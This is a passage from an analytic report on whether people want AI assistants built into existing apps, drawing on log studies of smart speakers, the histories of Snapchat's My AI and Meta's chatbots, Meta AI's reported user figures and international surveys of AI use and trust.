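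Owners can download a log of their commands, so researchers don't have to rely on people's memories. Garg and Sengupta report that an early log study by Bentley and colleagues (2018) found that a household's use settled down within the first few days. Mozilla describes another early study, led by Tawfiq Ammari. The longest records are in Trippas, Gallagher and Mackenzie (2024), *Re-evaluating the Command-and-Control Paradigm in Conversational Search Interactions*.

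| Log study | People | Length of the logs | Most common uses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ammari and colleagues | 82 Alexa users and 88 Google Home users | 210 days on average for Alexa, 110 for Google Home | Music, spoken searches, control of lights and other devices |
| Garg and Sengupta | 18 families with Google Home | 58 weeks on average | Adults: music and control of devices. Children: games, music, questions and small talk |
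| Trippas and colleagues | 173 Google Assistant users | More than two years | Control of devices, playing music and other audio, adjusting or stopping the sound |

People kept using their assistants, though sometimes with long gaps. The families Garg and Sengupta studied gave about 37 commands in a week when they used the speaker, but had an average of 15 weeks in which nobody in the household used it. One family stopped in the fifth week and did not start again until after the thirtieth. The mother said they had doubted its usefulness, worried that it was always listening, and unplugged it for many weeks, "But now, we are hooked to it." A 30-day retention test would have counted this family as lost. Trippas and colleagues found a similar split between people. The most active made more than 500 requests and other interactions a month, fairly steadily, while the least active often went months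 without any.

Use also stayed narrow. In the logs that Trippas and colleagues collected, about 63% of spoken commands were for controlling devices, playing something or adjusting the sound. More than half of all sessions consisted of a single interaction. Fewer than 2% of sessions included an answer taken from a web page, and the researchers found only 70 sessions with longer searches for information, from 26 of the 173 people. Yet 85% of the participants said they were at least slightly satisfied with the assistant, so people can evidently be content with one that they use mainly for simple commands.

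This is close to what the existing-task explanation predicts, which is that people settle on a few recurring uses for tasks they already did. The adults Garg and Sengupta studied kept trying new kinds of command but seldom made a habit of them. The important exception was controlling other devices. Most families had not bought the speaker for this, and began only as they acquired smart lamps and thermostats. Turning on a lamp is an old task, but few of these families would have named it beforehand as their reason for wanting an assistant.

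The same logs could also fit the capability argument. People may have kept to lights and music because little else worked reliably. Assistants of the time often misheard people or could not answer, and about 7% of the interactions in the Trippas logs were voice commands that the system did not recognise. We cannot tell from the logs which explanation is right, because nobody gave some of the households a much better assistant for comparison.

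The two studies also don't show what share of buyers kept using a speaker, because people who quickly stopped were unlikely to be included. Garg and Sengupta recruited families with a child who actively used one. Trippas and colleagues recruited people who identified themselves as Google Assistant users, then dropped anyone with 20 or fewer interactions.

### Snapchat's My AI

Snap, the company behind Snapchat, launched My AI in February 2023, about three months after ChatGPT appeared. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's technology and was at first available only to subscribers paying $3.99 a month. On 19 April Snap opened it to all users and pinned it above their conversations with friends, as Sternlicht (2023) reported in *Snapchat is making its ChatGPT-powered A.I. bot available to all users*. Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, thought Snapchat could be one of the best ways, perhaps the best,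 to communicate with AI.

Many Snapchat users objected to having My AI in the app. Benzinga's *Snapchat's My AI, Once Controversial, Sees 55% Year-Over-Year Growth* (2025) describes complaints that people could not avoid the bot, and parents' worries about teaching children to tell it from a person. *My AI*, a risk assessment by Common Sense Media, a group that advises families, reports that users had to pay for a subscription to opt out. The group's testers, using accounts that posed as teenagers, also got the bot to give advice on sex and on hiding alcohol.

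Before the wider launch, subscribers were sending My AI nearly 2 million messages a day, according to PhoneArena. That could mean about 200,000 people sending ten messages each, or a million sending two. Subscribers already liked Snapchat enough to pay for extras, so their enthusiasm was a poor guide to how other users would behave.

The next notable figure came two years later, in spring 2025, when Spiegel told investors that My AI's daily users in the United States had risen by more than 55% in a year. Without a starting number, the percentage doesn't show whether use was rare or widespread. The rise could have been from 1 million to 1.55 million or from 20 million to 31 million, in an app with 460 million daily users worldwide.

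The growth rate is still somewhat informative. Snap had already made My AI available to all its users in 2023, so the growth did not come from a wider rollout, and it far exceeded the 9% rise in Snapchat's daily users worldwide. Spiegel attributed the growth to improvements that made the bot more responsive, and the capability argument predicts this kind of jump.

But Snap did not publish a comparison between users of the old version and users of the improved one. Chatbots of every kind were gaining users at the time, so My AI may have grown mainly because people were getting used to chatbots. It may also have been losing market share to ChatGPT as it grew.

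Placement gave My AI its audience, but the complaints show that it can also put people off. Snap could learn more from its subscribers, who can remove the bot. If most subscribers who had tried it kept it, that would be modest evidence that they wanted it. Some people subscribe just to remove it, so the count would need to exclude them.

### Meta's characters and Discord's Clyde

By 2025 My AI had outlasted two other chatbot projects from its launch year. In September 2023 Meta introduced chatbots with celebrities' faces and invented names. Kendall Jenner's was called "Billie", Tom Brady's "Bru" and Snoop Dogg's "Dungeon Master", and people could talk to them in Messenger, Instagram and WhatsApp, according to TechRadar's *Meta's celebrity AI avatars go from celeb status to no-shows*.

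Meta evidently expected its celebrity chatbots to last. The technology writer M.G. Siegler notes that it spent millions of dollars on two-year licences and promised more characters within weeks, including one played by the adventurer Bear Grylls. The additional characters never appeared. Yurieff, Varnham O'Regan and Huang reported in *Meta Scraps Celebrity AI Chatbots That Fell Flat With Users* that Meta scrapped the chatbots less than a year after launch.

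Meta also gave AI characters their own social media profiles, including invented people such as "Grandpa Brian", a retired businessman. 404 Media's *Meta's AI Profiles Are Indistinguishable From Terrible Spam That Took Over Facebook* reported that the characters stopped posting after users "almost universally ignored them". According to Slashdot's summary of the article, posting ended in April 2024, and Meta had deleted 15 of the original 28 accounts by early 2025, when the article appeared.

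This is the clearest case of rejection among the social apps. Meta had the audience, the money and some of the most famous people in America, and users still weren't interested. The result counts against the strong form of the placement argument. The existing-task explanation accounts for it a little too easily. Few people had been trying to chat with strangers who looked like celebrities such as Tom Brady, but people do follow celebrities and talk to friends for fun, so anyone defending the project in 2023 could have named an existing task too.

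In 2023, Discord, a group-chat service popular with gamers, began testing a version of its Clyde bot that used OpenAI's technology and could join conversations when someone called on it. Discord shut this version down at the start of that December without a detailed public explanation. Demand may have been low, but Discord could also have closed it because each reply cost too much or because it worried about what Clyde might say to teenagers.

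### Has the public rejected Meta's assistants?

When Meta launched its personal agent Muse in September 2026, Hutchinson argued that the public had repeatedly rejected the company's digital assistants and that Zuckerberg was trying again anyway. He described Muse as basically the same as M, an assistant that takes on tasks for its user.

The resemblance is real, but M is a poor example of public rejection because only a few thousand people could use the full version. M was limited by the cost of human labour and the difficulty of automating open-ended requests, and both have changed greatly. Language models can now interpret a request without a training set for each kind of errand, and contractors no longer need to check every reply. Landowski's most cautious guess, ten years or more, was about right.

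Without M, the argument depends on the bots and the celebrity characters. People rejected both, but neither was much like an assistant that books a restaurant table. Other companies built most of the bots, and the characters were closer to entertainment than to assistance.

This reply answers an objection to Muse but gives no reason to expect that people will want it. M's testers had free help from humans, so even if they were enthusiastic, that would not show how many people would trust software with their money or keep using it after they stopped making novelty requests. Hutchinson may still be right about the outcome, but M's history gives little reason to think so.

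### The choice of cases

Failed assistants are easy to find because people remember the closures. Technology companies also close many products that have nothing to do with AI. To learn whether assistants do unusually badly, a researcher would need to list everything these companies added to their apps over the same years, regardless of how each product fared, and compare how long the assistants and the other features lasted.

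The reasons for closure are also hard to establish. In its statement about M, Facebook mentioned lessons learned but not the cost, and the best account of the trouble with automation comes from an unnamed person who spoke to The Information. Companies have good reason to call a failed product an experiment, though for M the description was partly true, since Facebook had always meant to learn from its testers.

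An assistant's survival is just as hard to interpret. Snap uses conversations with My AI to personalise advertising, according to Common Sense Media, so it might keep the bot even if most people ignored it. A company may also keep an unpopular assistant because it expects better models soon or because its rivals have one.

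## Company figures: Meta AI's targets and reported users

Meta launched Meta AI in September 2023, the same month as its celebrity chatbots. It dropped the chatbots within a year but added Meta AI to the search bars of four of the world's largest apps. Mark Zuckerberg set two public targets for the assistant, and by Meta's own count it met both.

### Two targets

In August 2024, The Information reported that Meta's first target was to make Meta AI the world's "most used AI assistant" by the end of the year, ahead of ChatGPT. Two Meta employees told the publication that the assistant already had at least 400 million monthly users and 40 million daily users. McKay puts monthly users at 500 million in September. The monthly figure was 600 million by December and more than 700 million by late January 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

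That January, Zuckerberg told investors that Meta AI was "already used by more people than any other assistant" (Meta, 2025). This claim is narrower than the target because it covers the number of users but not how often they return. An assistant with 700 million users who each return on three days a month would get less use than one with 300 million who return on ten. Outsiders could not easily check even this claim, because Meta counted monthly users and OpenAI counted weekly users of ChatGPT.

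Zuckerberg set the second target on the same call. He expected a "highly intelligent and personalized AI assistant" to reach more than a billion people in 2025, and he expected that assistant to be Meta AI. Fortune (2025) took this to mean that Meta AI would become the most widely used assistant in the industry. To get from 700 million users to a billion, Meta AI needed to grow by about 43% in eleven months.

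On 29 April 2025, Zuckerberg said in a video that a billion people were using Meta AI "across our apps", eNCA reported. At the annual shareholder meeting in late May, he gave the figure as a billion monthly users. The video also announced the standalone Meta AI app, which came out the same day and so could have added almost nothing to the total. The vast majority of the billion were therefore using the assistant inside Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

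| Date | Monthly users of Meta AI | Zuckerberg's target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2024 | At least 400 million | Most used assistant by the end of 2024 |
| September 2024 | About 500 million | The same |
| December 2024 | 600 million | The same |
| January 2025 | More than 700 million | More than a billion people in 2025 |
| May 2025 | 1 billion | The same, now met |
| October 2025 | More than 1 billion | |

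The last row comes from Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), in which finance chief Susan Li also said that the number of users was still growing. Between late January and late May 2025, Meta AI had gained about 75 million monthly users each month. At that pace it would have had almost 1.4 billion by the end of October. Meta would probably have announced 1.4 billion users, so growth had probably slowed, although "more than a billion" doesn't rule out the higher number.

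### Forty million a day

The August 2024 figure of 40 million daily users is older and less official than the billion, but it is more useful for judging demand. Dividing it by the monthly total gives the 10% stickiness calculated earlier, or three days of use a month. At the end of 2024, more than 3.3 billion people used at least one of Meta's apps each day. Forty million is about 1.2% of that, or roughly one in 80 daily users of Meta's apps.

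The monthly count implies much wider use. A billion is about 29% of the 3.5 billion people who used Meta's apps daily in September 2025. The true monthly share must have been somewhat lower, since more people use Meta's apps in a month than in a day. Still, the monthly count suggests that about a quarter of Meta's audience uses Meta AI, while the only daily figure suggests that nearly 99% did not use it on any given day.

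Fast growth temporarily lowers stickiness, but it can't explain much of the low ratio here. If a quarter of the 400 million users had joined at an even rate during that month, those new users would have had about 15 days each on average instead of 30. Correcting for the missing days would raise average use from 3 days a month to about 3.4.

People use Meta's other products far more often than Meta AI. Threads had just over 150 million daily users in October 2025 and had not yet reached 500 million monthly users, a milestone that Meta (2026) announced the following July. Its stickiness was therefore at least 30%, or nine days a month. Instagram had 3 billion monthly users in October 2025 and 2 billion daily users by July 2026, which suggests a stickiness of roughly two thirds. Meta AI could succeed with a much lower stickiness than Instagram, because most people need an assistant less often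 than they open Instagram to pass the time. But three days a month is light use even for a product people open only when they have a question.

Some of that use must still have been deliberate and regular. In a 30-day month, 40 million daily users amount to 1.2 billion days of use. If 300 million of the monthly users had opened the assistant on only one day, whether by mistake or out of curiosity, the other 100 million would have accounted for the remaining 900 million days. That averages nine days each, or about twice a week. If there were fewer one-day users, more people were returning, but less often.

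All of this depends on two rounded numbers from unnamed employees, one of them a minimum. If the monthly total was 450 million, stickiness was about 9%. An error of that size would not change the general conclusion that people used Meta AI lightly, but that conclusion applies to an assistant that was less than a year old and ran on much weaker models.

### How placement produced the counts

McKay attributes the growth to Meta's decision to put the chatbot in the search bars of Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Billions of people came across it there while looking for friends, groups or old messages, and they did not have to install anything or create an account.

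However, Meta changed the search bar in April 2024, five months before it counted 500 million users, so something else must have helped the total double by May 2025. One likely cause is that Meta was still opening the assistant to new countries. The assistant launched first in the United States, expanded to more than a dozen other countries in April 2024, reached Britain and Brazil that October, and began arriving in the European Union in March 2025. Hundreds of millions of people were seeing Meta AI for the first time while the count rose from 500 million to a billion. The rollout alone could have raised the total, as it did in the invented example.

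Meta has not published monthly user counts for each country, which would help separate the effect of the rollout from growing demand. If Meta AI kept gaining users in the United States long after everyone there had seen the button, people were probably finding uses for it or hearing about it from friends. If the American count peaked and then fell while newer countries made up the difference, the billion users would be due more to the rollout.

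Meta also added more ways to use Meta AI. On Facebook, for example, people can ask it about a post in their feed through a feature called Deep Dive. By October 2025, most Deep Dive answers in the United States came with related Reels, Meta's short videos. Someone who taps a suggested question and ends up watching a video has used Meta AI, at least by a loose definition, but may not think of that as consulting an assistant.

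Most daily use of Meta AI in 2024 reportedly came through WhatsApp and from outside the United States. Zuckerberg told investors in July 2026 that WhatsApp was still the "leading surface" on which people used the assistant.

Most Meta AI users live outside the United States, but so do most users of Meta's apps. The country has about 340 million people, so even if all of them used a Meta app daily, they would have made up only about a tenth of Meta's 3.3 billion daily users. An assistant equally popular everywhere would get about 90% of its use abroad. To show that people elsewhere want Meta AI more than Americans do, Meta would have to publish the share of its users in each country who use the assistant.

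Surveys of Americans, the most common kind, cover a small part of Meta AI's audience and may miss how people use it where WhatsApp is the main way to reach family, shops and employers. Where users live also affects how much they are worth to Meta, which earns much less per person in most other countries than in the United States.

WhatsApp's lead over Instagram and Facebook is more informative than the split between countries, because all three apps had the same assistant in a search bar. People may find it natural to type a question to Meta AI in an app where they already type to each other all day, which would favour the existing-task explanation over simple placement. But the lead may instead reflect differences in placement, because people also search their chats often and WhatsApp's prompts may have been harder to avoid.

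### After the April 2026 model

By early 2026 Meta AI had a huge audience but a poor reputation among people who follow AI closely. On 8 April Meta unveiled Muse Spark, the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, a research unit on which it had spent billions of dollars (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). Meta began using the model to run Meta AI across its apps.

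Zuckerberg had predicted a rise in usage six months earlier. On the October 2025 call, he told investors that Meta saw usage rise as it improved its models, and that putting a frontier model into Meta AI was a very large opportunity. This is the capability argument applied to an embedded assistant. His prediction deserves more weight than an explanation thought up afterwards, although he didn't say how large the rise would be.

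Within weeks of the rollout, sessions per user had grown by "double digits", according to PYMNTS's *Meta's AI Is Delivering but Comes With a Hefty Price Tag*. That could mean any increase from 10% to 99%. In July, Zuckerberg said the number of people using the assistant each day had risen by 60% since Meta rebuilt it and added Muse Spark, and was still growing quickly from week to week.

Zuckerberg said on Meta's earnings call that engagement per person with Meta AI had more than doubled between April and October 2026, but he did not define engagement. Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026), an abridged and partly machine-made Chinese translation of the call, says that time spent per person doubled. Zuckerberg discussed Meta AI separately from Muse, the newer personal agent, so Muse's launch did not directly inflate the figure.

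The 60% rise could reflect more frequent use or more users. If Meta AI had a billion monthly users before and after, its stickiness also rose by 60%, and existing users were coming back more often. A stickiness of 10%, for example, would have become 16%, or almost five days a month. If the monthly total also rose by 60%, to 1.6 billion, more people were using the assistant but no more often than before. Of the two, only more frequent use is the deeper engagement that a better model should produce. The rise in sessions per user suggests that at least some of the growth was of this kind, although Meta did not report whether it lasted until July.

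The October figure is similarly ambiguous because "per person" could mean per daily user or per monthly user. If the number of monthly users stayed level and daily users rose by 60%, engagement per monthly user would have risen by 60% without anyone spending longer on Meta AI in a day. The rest of the doubling would then require only 25% more engagement per day of use (2 ÷ 1.6 = 1.25). If Zuckerberg meant engagement per daily user, total engagement would have risen more than threefold (1.6 × 2 = 3.2), even if the number of daily users stopped growing in July.

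### Was it the model?

The increase is large on either reading, but Meta rebuilt the product at the same time. exchange4media's *Meta on track for personal superintelligence* quotes Zuckerberg saying that Muse Spark came out along with a "significantly upgraded new version of Meta AI". People who came back more often may have liked the answers, the new design, or a button that was easier to find.

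Before the July call, Meta also introduced an incognito mode on WhatsApp and in the Meta AI app for conversations that Meta cannot read, released an image model called Muse Image, and began selling smart glasses that came with Muse Spark. WhatsApp had record traffic during the World Cup final in July, which may have increased use of the assistant. Zuckerberg did not mention a comparison group that would control for such effects.

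A more ambitious assistant may need a better model. For example, a company can't build a useful shopping helper around a model that forgets what the customer asked for. A defender of the capability argument might therefore count the redesign as part of the improvement. But "capability" would then mean the whole product, and the argument would no longer imply that a better model alone would raise demand.

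Placement also doesn't easily explain these figures. People had been seeing Meta AI in the same apps for two years, so if prominence alone determined how much they used it, a new model should have made little difference. Placement could explain the figures only if the rebuilt assistant was also more prominent. That is possible, but greater prominence would have to account for a rise in engagement per person as well as in the number of daily users. On balance, the figures modestly support the view that quality affects how often people return to an embedded assistant, but they don't show how much of the effect came from the model.

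Meta could settle this easily. It regularly tests changes on part of its audience and reports effects much smaller than 60%. On the July call, for instance, Li credited a new ranking system for Reels with a 0.15% increase in Instagram sessions. If Meta had given one random group the old version of Meta AI with Muse Spark, and another the new version with the old model, it would know how much each change contributed. It may have run such a test without publishing the result.

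### What Meta does not publish

Meta's official results for the second quarter of 2026 give the number of people who used its apps each day, but no user count for Meta AI. Figures for the assistant come from remarks by Zuckerberg and Li, who seldom define their terms and use different measures from one call to the next. They switched from a monthly user total to the percentage rise in daily users, and then to engagement per person, so nobody outside Meta can follow one measure from 2024 to 2026.

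The most serious omission is retention, which Meta has never published for Meta AI. The only evidence comes from outside estimates and surveys. Meta evidently does measure retention, and is willing to discuss it for other products when it is good. In October 2025 Zuckerberg said retention was "looking good so far" for Vibes, Meta's feed of AI-made videos. In July 2026 Li said that more than 80% of those who engaged with a tool for adjusting their Facebook feed were retained. A year after the Vibes remark, Zuckerberg compared Muse's early retention favourably with that of Threads.

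That makes the silence about Meta AI only a little suspicious. A company has reasons to hide even good figures from its rivals, and retention for an assistant that people open by accident would look poor even if the people who wanted it kept using it. Meta might be publishing the most flattering figures it has, or the ones that best fit the message it wants to give that quarter.

Meta does not publish messages per user either. The nearest substitute is an October 2025 claim that people had made more than 20 billion images with its products. That averages about 20 images for each of a billion monthly users over about two years, or less than one a month. The average probably combines a small group of enthusiasts who made thousands each with a great many people who made none. The total is also cumulative, so it would have kept rising even if most people had lost interest.

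Without a current daily total, the starting point of the 60% rise is unknown. The next table shows what the rise would mean if Meta AI had a billion monthly users just before the April 2026 change. The figures for stickiness (daily users as a share of monthly users) are assumptions; 10% was the value in August 2024.

| Assumed stickiness before the change | Daily users before | Daily users after a 60% rise | Share of the 3.6 billion who used Meta's apps daily |
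| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 50 million | 80 million | 2.2% |
| 10% | 100 million | 160 million | 4.4% |
| 20% | 200 million | 320 million | 8.9% |

Every row is consistent with Meta's public statements. Meta AI is a minor but recently more popular part of Meta's apps in the first row, and one of the largest AI products in the world in the last. Even in the last row, more than nine in ten of Meta's daily users don't use it on a given day. Meta says the number of daily Meta AI users has since kept rising, but the daily audience for Meta's apps has also grown, reaching 3.64 billion in the third quarter, according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026).

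Meta also doesn't break down the assistant's users by app or report how many people see it, so readers can't calculate what share of those people the billion users represent. It doesn't report how many people use the assistant without typing anything either, which would show how much of the total came from suggestions and stray taps.

### Scale before revenue

At the May 2025 shareholder meeting, Zuckerberg joked that a billion monthly users "doesn't seem like it's at scale for us". McKay reported that Meta planned to focus on growth and on making the assistant more personal, and to earn money from it later, perhaps through paid recommendations or a subscription for more computing power.

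Meta took the same approach with Threads, which it launched in 2023 but did not finish opening to advertising worldwide until the second quarter of 2026. Showing ads too early can drive people away before they form a habit, and Meta can afford to wait because Facebook and Instagram make so much money. In July 2026, Zuckerberg said it would be "foolish" to sell all of Meta's computing capacity for a quick profit when the company could use it to build more valuable products.

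Li's argument depends more explicitly on placement. She said Meta's distribution advantages should let it serve AI products to its 3.6 billion users whether or not its models were at the frontier, though frontier models would open up new markets. If she is right, Meta can survive a weak model or two, as it did in 2025, because it will still have an audience when it releases a better one. The rise in use after April 2026 fits this account well.

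By mid-2026 Meta was selling a subscription, Meta One, that adds tools and AI features across its apps. The revenue category that includes Meta One reached $1 billion in the second quarter, less than 2% of Meta's total revenue of $60.8 billion. Much of that $1 billion came from businesses paying to send WhatsApp messages, so Meta AI's direct income from users must have been very small. Free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell to $784 million that quarter from $8.5 billion a year earlier, and was negative in the third quarter.

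Investors were losing patience, and Meta's shares fell 10% after the July results, according to *扎克伯格All in AI* (钟, 2026). The article quotes Mike Proulx of the research firm Forrester, who compared Meta's AI spending to its spending on the metaverse, a virtual-reality project that had lost the company tens of billions of dollars. In both cases, he said, Meta spent heavily before proving there was demand. He accepted one difference, which is that people are adopting AI and getting value from it.

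According to Adams (2026), in *Meta touts industry-leading ad revenue growth, but AI unease rises*, Zuckerberg answered that faster revenue growth showed the investment was already paying off, but not everyone was convinced. His argument is a good one for the spending as a whole, since the same data centres improve Meta's advertising and recommendations, but better-targeted ads are not evidence that people want an assistant. On the July call, Bernstein analyst Mark Shmulik asked whether ordinary consumers would ever use AI as more than a "glorified search tool". Zuckerberg replied that new capabilities lead to new products every year or so, and talked mainly about the personal agent Meta had not yet released.

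The case for scale is weaker for an assistant than for a social network. Each new member made Facebook more useful to existing members, so a large audience was valuable in itself and hard for a rival to copy. Someone who asks Meta AI for a recipe gains almost nothing from the other billion users and can switch to another assistant without losing touch with friends. Zuckerberg does expect Muse, whose agents are meant to work with one another on behalf of their owners, to become more useful as more people join. For Meta AI, a large audience is valuable mainly if people use the assistant regularly, because advertising and subscriptions both depend on that.

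## Surveys and outside measurement of embedded assistants

Outsiders can fill the gaps in Meta's figures by surveying people or by estimating an app's use from a sample of phones. One clear advantage of surveys over company figures is that researchers ask the same question about every assistant.

### Six countries in 2025

The most useful survey is the *Generative AI and News Report 2025*, from Oxford University's Reuters Institute. In June and July 2025, the polling firm YouGov questioned about 2,000 people online in each of six countries: Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The share who used any generative AI weekly had risen from 18% to 34% since a similar survey in spring 2024, and the share who had ever used it had risen from 40% to 61%.

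| Assistant | Weekly use, 2024 | Weekly use, 2025 | Had heard of it, 2025 | Net trust, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 11% | 22% | 73% | +12 |
| Gemini | 4% | 11% | 50% | +7 |
| Meta AI | 3% | 9% | 46% | −4 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4% | 6% | 32% | +5 |
| Snapchat's My AI | 2% | 2% | 17% | Too close to zero to be meaningful |

These figures are averages across the six countries. The sample was not random, because online panels consist mostly of people who sign up to answer surveys. YouGov set quotas for age, gender, region and political leaning, but such panels still include too many well-educated people and nobody who is offline. Actual AI use may therefore be somewhat lower. No conventional margin of error applies, and the Reuters Institute generally ignores differences of two percentage points or less.

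Meta AI's weekly use tripled, a faster rise than ChatGPT's, but Meta was still rolling out the assistant for much of that time. My AI stayed at 2% in the survey, while Snap reported that the assistant's daily users in the United States rose by more than 55% in a year. Rounding could explain the apparent conflict, since a rise from 1.5% to 2.4% would appear as 2% in both years. The survey also excludes people under 18, an important group for Snapchat.

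Meta AI use was much higher in Argentina than in the other countries. In Argentina, 13% of people said they used it daily and another 11% weekly, so 24% used it at least once a week. The six-country average was 9%, which means the other five must have averaged about 6%.

| Country | Had not heard of Meta AI | Had heard of it but never used it | Had used it only once or twice | Used it at least monthly |
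| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Argentina | 37% | 11% | 18% | 33% |
| United States | 42% | 30% | 12% | At most 16% |
| United Kingdom | 44% | 35% | 9% | At most 12% |
| France | 58% | 27% | 8% | At most 7% |
| Denmark | 64% | 23% | 6% | At most 7% |

Outside Argentina, the last column is what remains after subtracting the other answers, so it includes a few people who said they didn't know. In Japan, 79% had not heard of Meta AI, and at most 8% had ever used it.

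Placement explains part of this pattern. Three quarters of Argentines use WhatsApp, while Meta AI had reached the European Union only about three months before the survey. But Meta AI had been available in Britain since the previous October, and WhatsApp is very popular there too, yet 35% of British respondents had heard of the assistant but never used it, three times the share in Argentina. Argentines were also keener on AI in general, with 51% using some generative AI tool each week, compared with 28% in Britain.

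The same answers are the nearest thing to public retention data for Meta AI. In Argentina, about 35% of those who had tried it had used it only once or twice, compared with 28% for ChatGPT. In the United States the figures were at least 43% for Meta AI and 33% for ChatGPT, and in Britain they were about 43% for both. Meta AI's share was higher in two of the three countries, though not by a wide margin, as might be expected for an assistant that people come across while messaging rather than look for. Some of those who had used an assistant only once or twice may have been new users who later came back.

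Among Argentines who used Meta AI at least monthly, 39% said they used it daily, close to ChatGPT's 42%. If "daily" is taken literally, Meta AI's stickiness among them was at least 39%, about four times the 10% implied by Meta employees' figures for August 2024. Part of the gap may be because Meta AI had a better model by 2025 and Argentina is an unusually favourable country. The survey also leaves out accidental users, who lower a company's stickiness figure but are unlikely to tell a pollster that they use the assistant.

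### The 2026 edition

The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) added Australia, Finland and Norway to the survey. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026), an article by one of the survey's researchers, reports that weekly use of generative AI reached 51% in the original six countries. In the United States, where growth had been slow the year before, weekly use rose from 36% to 49%.

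fg-zettelkasten's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), a page of research notes on the survey, gives more detail. YouGov questioned people between mid-August and late September 2026, several months after Meta put its Muse Spark model into Meta AI. ChatGPT's weekly use had risen from 22% to 34%, and daily use of any generative AI from 16% to 28%. The notes name Gemini, Copilot and Claude as other assistants that grew. They don't mention Meta AI, which could mean that it grew little or just that the notes are brief.

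The new edition also covered where people had come across AI in services they used for other purposes. Only 21% recalled seeing it in a social or messaging app in the past week, compared with 57% who recalled AI answers in a search engine. The 21% is surprisingly low, given how prominently Meta's apps display Meta AI. Many people must overlook the assistant or forget seeing it.

### Age

In the 2025 survey, 47% of people aged 18 to 24 used ChatGPT weekly, compared with 9% of those aged 55 and over. Meta AI and Copilot had no real age gap. The Reuters Institute thinks this is probably because both are built into products that people of all ages already use.

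Roughly 9% of people in every age group used Meta AI weekly. Older people were about as likely to use it as ChatGPT, while the youngest adults were about five times more likely to use ChatGPT. This is good evidence that putting an assistant inside an app people already use changes who uses it. A 60-year-old who would never sign up for ChatGPT may well type a question into WhatsApp. The pattern would also fit if young people knew about Meta AI but preferred to ask their questions elsewhere.

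Accidental use could also make the differences between age groups look smaller, if older people are more likely to tap the assistant by mistake and then report that they use it. The survey had no question about how people came to use each assistant, so it can't rule this out.

American data suggest that the pattern may not extend to teenagers. Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily* reports that 59% of teenagers in a Pew Research Center survey had used ChatGPT and 20% had used Meta AI. Pew surveyed 1,458 teenagers, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT is the default AI for US teens*. In Pew's survey of adults a few months later, the figures were 44% and 14%. Teenagers were therefore about 1.3 times as likely as adults to have used ChatGPT and 1.4 times as likely to have used Meta AI, so on this comparison embedding did not narrow the gap between the two age groups.

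### Trust

About 12% of people in the six countries trusted Meta AI, and the same share trusted Copilot. Meta AI's net trust score, the percentage who trust it minus the percentage who distrust it, was −4, so about 16% distrusted it. About 7% distrusted Copilot.

Meta AI is better known than Copilot, so more people had an opinion of it, but that doesn't fully explain the difference in distrust. Assuming that only people who had heard of an assistant expressed distrust, about 35% of those who knew of Meta AI distrusted it, compared with 22% for Copilot and 23% for ChatGPT.

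Microsoft also builds Copilot into products that people use for other reasons, but Copilot did not do badly in the survey. Distrust of Meta itself is therefore a more likely explanation for its assistant's poor result than distrust of any assistant people didn't ask for. Unease about an AI in an app where people hold private conversations may also contribute. The survey did not test either reason.

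It is less clear that distrust keeps people from using the assistant. More people used Meta AI each week than Copilot, even though Meta AI scored worse. Simon reports that 64% of users in the 2026 survey gave faster and easier answers as a main reason for using AI, while only 21% said it gave them more reliable information than other sources. People also continue to use chatbots they know make mistakes. Pew's *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 57% of Americans who get news from chatbots say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes.

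Trust does seem to matter for news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of its annual Digital News Report, covers standalone chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Worldwide, 10% of people used them for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, but only 1% called them their main source. Press Gazette's *news publishing trends for 2026* (2026) reports that use for news rose to 14% in South Korea but did not rise in Britain or the United States.

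People used chatbots for news more in countries where trust in them for news was higher, and this correlation was much stronger than the one for social media. Among chatbot users, 44% trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. The Reuters Institute suggests that people open a chatbot for news deliberately, so those who distrust chatbots don't do it, whereas people come across news on social media while doing something else.

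If that is right, an assistant in a search bar should behave more like social media, and Meta AI should lose fewer users to distrust than a standalone app would. Meta AI's wide use and negative trust fit this idea. But causation could also run the other way, since people may come to trust a chatbot because they have used it and found it good enough.

### AI answers in search

Search engines are the clearest example of people seeing AI output without choosing to use AI. In the 2025 survey, 54% of people said they had seen an AI-generated answer to one of their searches in the past week. That is far more than the 34% who had used any of the assistants on the list, even though Google had introduced its AI summaries to most users only in the previous year or so.

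Google had apparently not introduced its AI summaries in France, where 29% of respondents reported seeing an AI answer, compared with an average of about 59% in the other five countries. So exposure depended heavily on whether a company had switched the feature on. Some of the French 29% will have seen AI answers in other search engines, but others were probably mistaken, so self-reported exposure should be treated with caution. Across the six countries, 19% didn't know whether they had seen an AI answer.

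Among those who had seen AI answers, half said they trusted them. A third said they always or often clicked the links in them, and 28% said they rarely or never did. Pew analysed what Google users did in March 2025, which provides a check on such self-reports. People who saw an AI summary were less likely to click through to other websites than people who did not (Lieb, 2025, *Google users are less likely to click on links*). Many people evidently get what they need from the summary, so they are using AI even though they never asked for it.

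*Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that by late 2026, 77% of American adults came across AI summaries at least sometimes. In February, 60% had said they read them. The two questions were asked months apart, but together the answers suggest that a sizeable minority see the summaries and skip them. The success of search summaries is also a poor guide to how many people will use Meta AI, because a summary answers a question the person has already typed, while an assistant in a messaging app usually has to wait for one.

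### Surveys of Americans

Pew recruits its survey panel at random, so its results represent the United States better than those from an opt-in sample. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026*. About half used chatbots, and roughly a quarter used them daily. Pew Research Center's chart *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026) shows the share who "ever use" each chatbot: 44% for ChatGPT, 24% for Gemini, 17% for Copilot and 14% for Meta AI. Pew did not ask adults about My AI.

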